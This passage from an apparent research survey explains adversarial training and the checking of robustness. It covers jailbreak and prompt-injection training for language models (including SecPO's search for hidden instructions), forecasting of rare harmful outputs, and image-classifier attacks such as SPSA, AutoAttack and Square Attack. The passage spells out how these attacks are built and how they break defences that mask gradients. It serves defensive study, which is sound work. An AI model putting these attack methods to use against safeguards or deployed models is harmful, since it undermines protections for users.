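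Altering the embeddings of the rephrased text also worked better than training on the two kinds of alteration separately. Separate training left 22.5% of requests open to at least one attack, which was 7.5 points more. The test used only 40 requests, so that difference is three requests. On Llama 3 8B, the difference was 12.5 points in the same direction.

Generating the altered prompts during training also improved robustness. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated them all in advance against the original Llama model, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25.0% to 52.5%. But robustness made models refuse more harmless requests. With the combined method, the Llama model's score on those requests fell from 98.0% to 40.0%.

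Small test sets and differences in set-up make these results hard to compare. Xhonneux and colleagues found that repeated rewriting succeeded 40% of the time against the GCG-trained model and 10% against their embedding-trained one. Dékány and colleagues tested the released versions of these models and found rates of 7.5% and 42.5% respectively, which reverses the ranking. Both groups used the first 40 or so requests from the same benchmark, so details of the attack or the prompt format probably matter a lot.

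### Training results from 2026

Hu and colleagues argue that searching harder around each training prompt can't fix a lack of variety in the prompts. A model may resist an optimised string of tokens yet comply when the same request is in the past tense. They therefore began with random sampling. For each of 100 harmful requests, they used a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given answer, to sample 1,000 prompts. They kept the 16 that got the most harmful responses from the model they planned to train, and ran gradient ascent on the embeddings of those prompts during training.

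The first stage is a form of worst-of-k that keeps the top 1.6% of draws and runs only once, before training. The draws come from natural-sounding text, since sampling uniformly from all token sequences would almost never produce a readable sentence. Hu and colleagues report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods. They also prove that training on sampled prompts approximates training on all natural prompts, with an error of at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how far the diffusion model's prompts are from natural ones. Nobody knows ε in practice, so the bound explains why a better generator should help but does not certify a particular model.

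Adaptive search without gradients has also worked as an inner adversary. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained models to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a web page or email for an AI agent to read. One language model proposes hidden instructions, the model in training responds, and a third model scores the result. The scores guide the next proposals, and training uses the best of 240 proposals.

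This search lowered the success rates of three strong attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with training on fixed, simulated injections. A new training loss lowered them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. With both changes, attacks on a 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in 8.8% of agent tasks when the attacker had 800 attempts per task, compared with 78.8% for the earlier defence. Chen and colleagues detected no loss of ability on nine benchmarks of ordinary tasks.

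### Forecasting the worst of many samples

Even a model that passes every test may fail once it handles billions of prompts. The rank bound limits the share of prompts that are worse than the worst one found, but not how much worse they are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to estimate this from the pattern of the highest risks in a small sample. They define a prompt's risk p as the probability that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. The method has four steps:

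1. Draw between 100 and 1,000 random prompts and estimate p for each.
2. Take the ten highest values and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the share that corresponds to a larger number of prompts, n.

A straight line here means that the highest risk among n prompts follows

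−ln p(n) = C · n^(−c)

where C and c are positive constants from the fit. Suppose the highest risk is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln p by two thirds. The forecast is about 0.2% for 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for 100,000, even though nothing in the small sample came close to those levels.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

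The extrapolation assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the sample, and that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. If a rare kind of prompt causes failures but never appears in the sample, the extrapolated line can't account for those failures. The jumps that Nugent and Deng proved possible in their scene searches pose the same problem. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would take six.

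The forecasts also assume that users don't adapt their prompts to the model's responses. They estimate the worst result from many random draws, but a guided search can find far worse. Jones and colleagues note that guided searches can err in the other direction, by finding failures too rare ever to occur in ordinary use.

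## How can one tell that an inner adversary is too weak?

One can test an inner adversary by freezing the model's weights, attacking the model with a larger budget and a different kind of search, and comparing the resulting losses with those the inner adversary finds. If the other attacks find much higher losses, the inner adversary is too weak. If they find no higher losses, it may be strong enough, but no search can prove that.

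The training loss can't settle the question, because it falls both when the model becomes more robust and when the search starts to miss the alterations that still cause errors. During catastrophic overfitting, for example, accuracy under the training attack goes up while robustness disappears. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap a name:

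obscurity = worst-case loss − loss that the adversary finds

Nobody can compute the exact gap between a large network's worst-case loss and the loss the inner adversary finds, because the worst case is unknown. But any stronger attack gives a lower bound on that gap. If the inner adversary finds an average loss of 0.9 and another attack finds 2.3 on the same images, the gap is at least 1.4.

### Gradient masking

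A model masks its gradients if they mislead or stall an attack even though Δ still contains high-loss inputs. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, shows what a weak inner adversary does to training. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 therefore used seven steps of a gradient attack designed for the encoded values. The network was 80% accurate under that attack. Alterations computed on a different network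 lowered its accuracy to 67% without using the defended network's gradients.

Athalye and colleagues then kept the encoding unchanged on the forward pass but replaced its jumps with smooth ramps on the backward pass. An attack using these approximate gradients reduced accuracy to 30%, below the 47% they measured for ordinary adversarial training without the encoding. They attribute the difference to the weak attack used in training, which did not make the network robust to a stronger one.

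They list five signs of gradient masking:

- A single gradient step causes more errors than many steps do.
- An attack without gradients causes more errors than one with gradients.
- Some images survive even when the attack may change them without limit.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more draws, finds errors where gradient ascent finds none.
- Raising the limit ε does not cause more errors.

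These signs work for small pixel changes. With rotations, random sampling can beat gradient ascent even on ordinary networks, because their gradients are correct but of little use.

Masking can also come from rounding. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked networks that classify marks on ballots and found that some were so confident that their gradients rounded to zero. On one network, the attack's success did not rise steadily with ε, which is a version of the fifth sign.

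A model that shows none of the signs may still mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises later researchers for treating the list as a conclusive test.

### Estimating the gradient from samples

Uesato and colleagues exposed several defences with SPSA, a method from 1992 that estimates a gradient from loss values alone:

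1. Draw a vector v that has +1 or −1 at random for each colour value.
2. Compute the loss at x + cv and at x − cv, where c is a small number.
3. Divide the difference by 2c and multiply the result by v.
4. Average the results over many random vectors, and take a step in that direction.

Each vector gives a very noisy estimate, but the noise averages out. In the linear model with 3,072 equally weighted colour values, 256 vectors give the right sign for about 61% of the values. One full-size step along those signs achieves 23% of the maximum rise in loss, whereas the best of 512 uniform draws, which use the same number of loss evaluations, achieves about 3%. With 8,192 vectors, as Uesato and colleagues used, about 95% of the signs are right.

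One defence compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it, which blocks the gradient. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 15% against alterations computed for the undefended network, and 0% against SPSA. Another defence, PixelDefend, used a second network to clean up each image. SPSA lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to about 10%.

SPSA lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 51%, and PGD lowered it to 47%. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images. This is good evidence that PGD was not stalling on this network, but only because SPSA had a large budget. With 256 vectors per step instead of 8,192, SPSA left an undefended ImageNet network at 29% accuracy, although its true robust accuracy was zero.

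SPSA is still used for this purpose, sometimes with very small samples. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) averages estimates from 16 or 32 random vectors per step, and treats the fact that SPSA is weaker than PGD as confirmation that most of its models do not mask gradients. In a linear model with 784 equally weighted pixels, 16 vectors give the right gradient sign for only 56% of the pixels. The check did expose one model that masks gradients, but with so few vectors it could easily have missed others.

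### More steps and restarts

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed training networks to give similar scores to pairs of images. It reported that pairing unaltered images, which needs no inner adversary, was competitive with adversarial training on two data sets. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested this method and a related one, logit squeezing, which keeps all scores small. The table shows robust accuracy on MNIST with ε = 76.5 on the 0–255 scale.

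| Attack | Clean logit pairing | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps of 2.55 | 62.4% | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| PGD, 200 steps of 50 | 29.1% | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| PGD, 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts | 4.1% | 5.0% | 88.0% |
| SPSA, 200 steps | 44.8% | 54.1% | 92.9% |

The first attack used the standard settings of the time. Its steps added up to 102 units, too few to cross the allowed range of 153. Longer steps helped, but restarts mattered most. For some images, the attack caused an error from only a few starting points. On the networks of Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, 100,000 starts ended at similar losses. A wide spread of final losses across restarts is therefore a sign that the inner adversary may be too weak.

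SPSA missed most of these errors, even though it is a gradient-free search. It still follows an estimate of the local slope, so it gets stuck on small peaks in the surface much as PGD does.

### AutoAttack

Choosing the number of steps, the number of restarts and a second search by hand can lead to mistakes. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack. An image counts as robust only if none of the four makes the model misclassify it.

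Two of them use Auto-PGD, which starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. It then continues from the best point so far. In the earlier example where steps of 2 alternate between δ = 4 and δ = 6, halving the step would let the search reach the peak at 5.

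One version of Auto-PGD maximises cross-entropy. The gradient of cross-entropy nearly vanishes when a network is very confident, and the computer may round it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing a single prediction. The other version therefore uses a ratio that ignores the scale of the scores. In its basic form, it is

−(z_y − highest score among the wrong classes) / (z₁ − z₃)

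Here z_y is the score of the right class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the right class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 5, the ratio is −0.4, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. AutoAttack uses an adapted form of this loss once for each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients but looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search. The table shows why Croce and Hein included all of them. The k-winners-take-all network's activation function makes its output discontinuous.

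| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, replacement for cross-entropy in training | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

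On the second network, a researcher who used only cross-entropy would have reported nearly 90% robust accuracy for a model that had 0%. On the third, FAB found no errors and random search beat every gradient attack. Across 49 networks, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all cases but one, and the difference was more than ten percentage points in 13 cases.

### How Square Attack searches 3,072 dimensions

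Uniform sampling is hopeless against pixel limits in high dimensions, yet Square Attack also draws its changes at random. The difference is that it keeps what works. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe the procedure for a limit on each colour value:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each stripe's colour values by +ε or −ε at random.
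2. Pick a square at a random position. For each of the three colours, choose +ε or −ε at random and apply it to the whole square.
3. Run the network on the result. Keep the change if it brings the network closer to an error, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares, and stop at the first error.

A calculation on the linear model shows how much step 3 achieves. Suppose that each proposal resets a single colour value to +ε or −ε and the search keeps only improvements. After t evaluations, it has on average reached a share

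1 − exp(−t / 2d)

of the maximum rise, where d is the number of colour values. With d = 3,072, it gets halfway after about 4,300 evaluations, while uniform sampling needs at least 10¹⁶⁷ draws. The search needs no gradient for this because it never has to get thousands of signs right at once.

Two other choices make the search faster on real networks. Every proposal changes colour values by the full ε, so the search wastes no evaluations on small changes. The changed pixels also form squares, which suit convolutional networks because each filter reads a small patch of the image. With 36 pixels to change, a 3 × 3 filter fits entirely inside a 6 × 6 square at 16 positions, but inside a 3 × 12 strip at only 10. On an undefended ImageNet network, the search took an average of 401 queries to cause an error when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs, and 73 when it changed squares with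 one sign per colour.

Square Attack also did well where PGD had stalled. One run of up to 20,000 queries lowered the accuracy of the two logit methods to 6.1% and 2.6%, about as low as PGD got with 10,000 restarts. On an MNIST network, when the perturbation's Euclidean length was limited, PGD with 100 starts lowered accuracy to 36.0%, while Square Attack lowered it to 2.4%. But Square Attack is weaker than the gradient attacks on most CIFAR-10 networks, so it works better as a check on them than as a replacement.

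### AutoAttack in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimal test, and in their own results it overestimated the robustness of the k-winners-take-all network. Square Attack with twice as many queries and ten restarts lowered that network's accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, compared with 18.5% for the full AutoAttack. RobustBench also lists the best known accuracy next to AutoAttack's, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes.

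An adversary with useful gradients and a large budget can still be too weak if it pursues the wrong goal. Some defences add a "dummy" class for each real class and train the network to put altered cat images, for example, in the dummy cat class, which the final prediction counts as cat. AutoAttack lowers the score of the real cat class, which mostly pushes the image into the dummy cat class and leaves the final prediction unchanged. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, attacked both classes at once and lowered the accuracy of one such defence on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 29.52%.

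The software can also make an attack weak. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared each of 102 attacks with their best combined result. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% for optimality with one software library and 26% with another. They trace such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A simple precaution is to run the attack on an undefended network first, where accuracy should fall to almost zero.

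Researchers disagree about whether AutoAttack's 100 gradient steps are enough. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses only 40, because vulnerable images are usually misclassified early. Liang and colleagues ran Auto-PGD for longer and found that the default limit usually stops it before it reaches its highest loss. Both can be right, since the loss can keep rising after the predicted label has changed, but the longer run is better for judging an inner adversary.

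### A procedure for checking

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises widely used advice from Carlini and colleagues: adapt the attack to the defence, use diverse attacks and check that they have converged. For an inner adversary, this leads to five checks:

1. Freeze the weights and raise the number of steps, or the number of draws k, until the loss found levels off.
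2. Add random restarts.
3. Run a search of the other kind.
4. Try alterations that fooled other models.
5. Evaluate the finished model with a larger budget than training used.

The first four checks are worth repeating at several points in training, since robustness can disappear within 100 batches. Adding a few attack steps is not enough to detect this, because a collapsed network can resist three steps of PGD and still fail under ten.

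The earlier rotation example can show how the checks work if we add a narrow spike to it. The loss then has nine peaks that reach 1, one that reaches 5, and a spike that reaches 10 but is only 0.006° wide, all within a 60° range. The inner adversary takes five gradient steps of 0.3° from one random start and finds an average loss of about 1.2.

Running more steps can fail to expose a weak adversary. The average rises to 1.4 with ten steps and is still 1.4 with 200, so the search has levelled off far below the maximum. A plateau is equally weak evidence that random draws have found the maximum, since a later draw can always land in a small region that the others missed.

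Restarting the search from more points can show that an inner adversary is too weak. With 20 starts the average loss rises to 4.5, and with 50 it is nearly 5, so the inner adversary finds only about a quarter of the loss that a longer search finds. Restarts miss peaks that almost no starting point leads to, and they can't help if the gradient is zero everywhere.

Agreement between two kinds of search is weak evidence that they found the maximum if both miss the same regions. The spike fills one ten-thousandth of the range, so random sampling would need about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of hitting it. With 400 draws, the best value averages 4.9, which makes 5 look like the maximum. In pixel space, the second search should be something like Square Attack, because uniform draws would miss almost everything. In a scene generator, it could be an adaptive search with many restarts.

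Alterations that make other models fail can reveal that the adversary is too weak. Suppose another model fails at an angle inside the spike, and that angle gives a loss of 8 on the model under test. One extra evaluation has then found a failure that hundreds of draws missed. Nugent and Deng's cross-model test exposed failures this way. Such a test can't find a failure that only one model has. If the borrowed alterations do little harm, that is little evidence that the adversary is strong enough, since they may not suit the new model.

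**A larger final budget.** A grid with points 0.001° apart would put about six points in the spike and find a loss of at least 8.5. It takes 60,000 evaluations per image, which is feasible for a test but not for every training update. The grid could still miss a narrower spike, and one this fine would be impossible with three parameters. A coarser grid can still be useful, as Yang and colleagues showed when their finer grid for rotations and shifts lowered accuracy only slightly.

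The last check matters most for the finished model, because training against a weak attack can still produce a robust model, as it did with gradient ascent over rotations. If the first four checks show that the inner adversary is weak but the model withstands much stronger attacks, there may be little reason to change the training.

Each of these checks can show that a search is too weak, but even a plateau in all of them doesn't prove that the search has found the maximum. Ruling out a higher loss requires formal verification, which computes an upper bound on the loss over all of Δ. For one MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested, verification proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack found errors that limit it to at most 93.96%. The attacks therefore missed errors on at most 0.64% of the images.

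Such close agreement is unusual, and it arises partly because the network's designers trained it to be easy to verify. For other networks, the proven limits can be very loose. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, raised the proven robust accuracy of an MNIST network with random weights from 60.2% to 74.6% just by improving the proof method.
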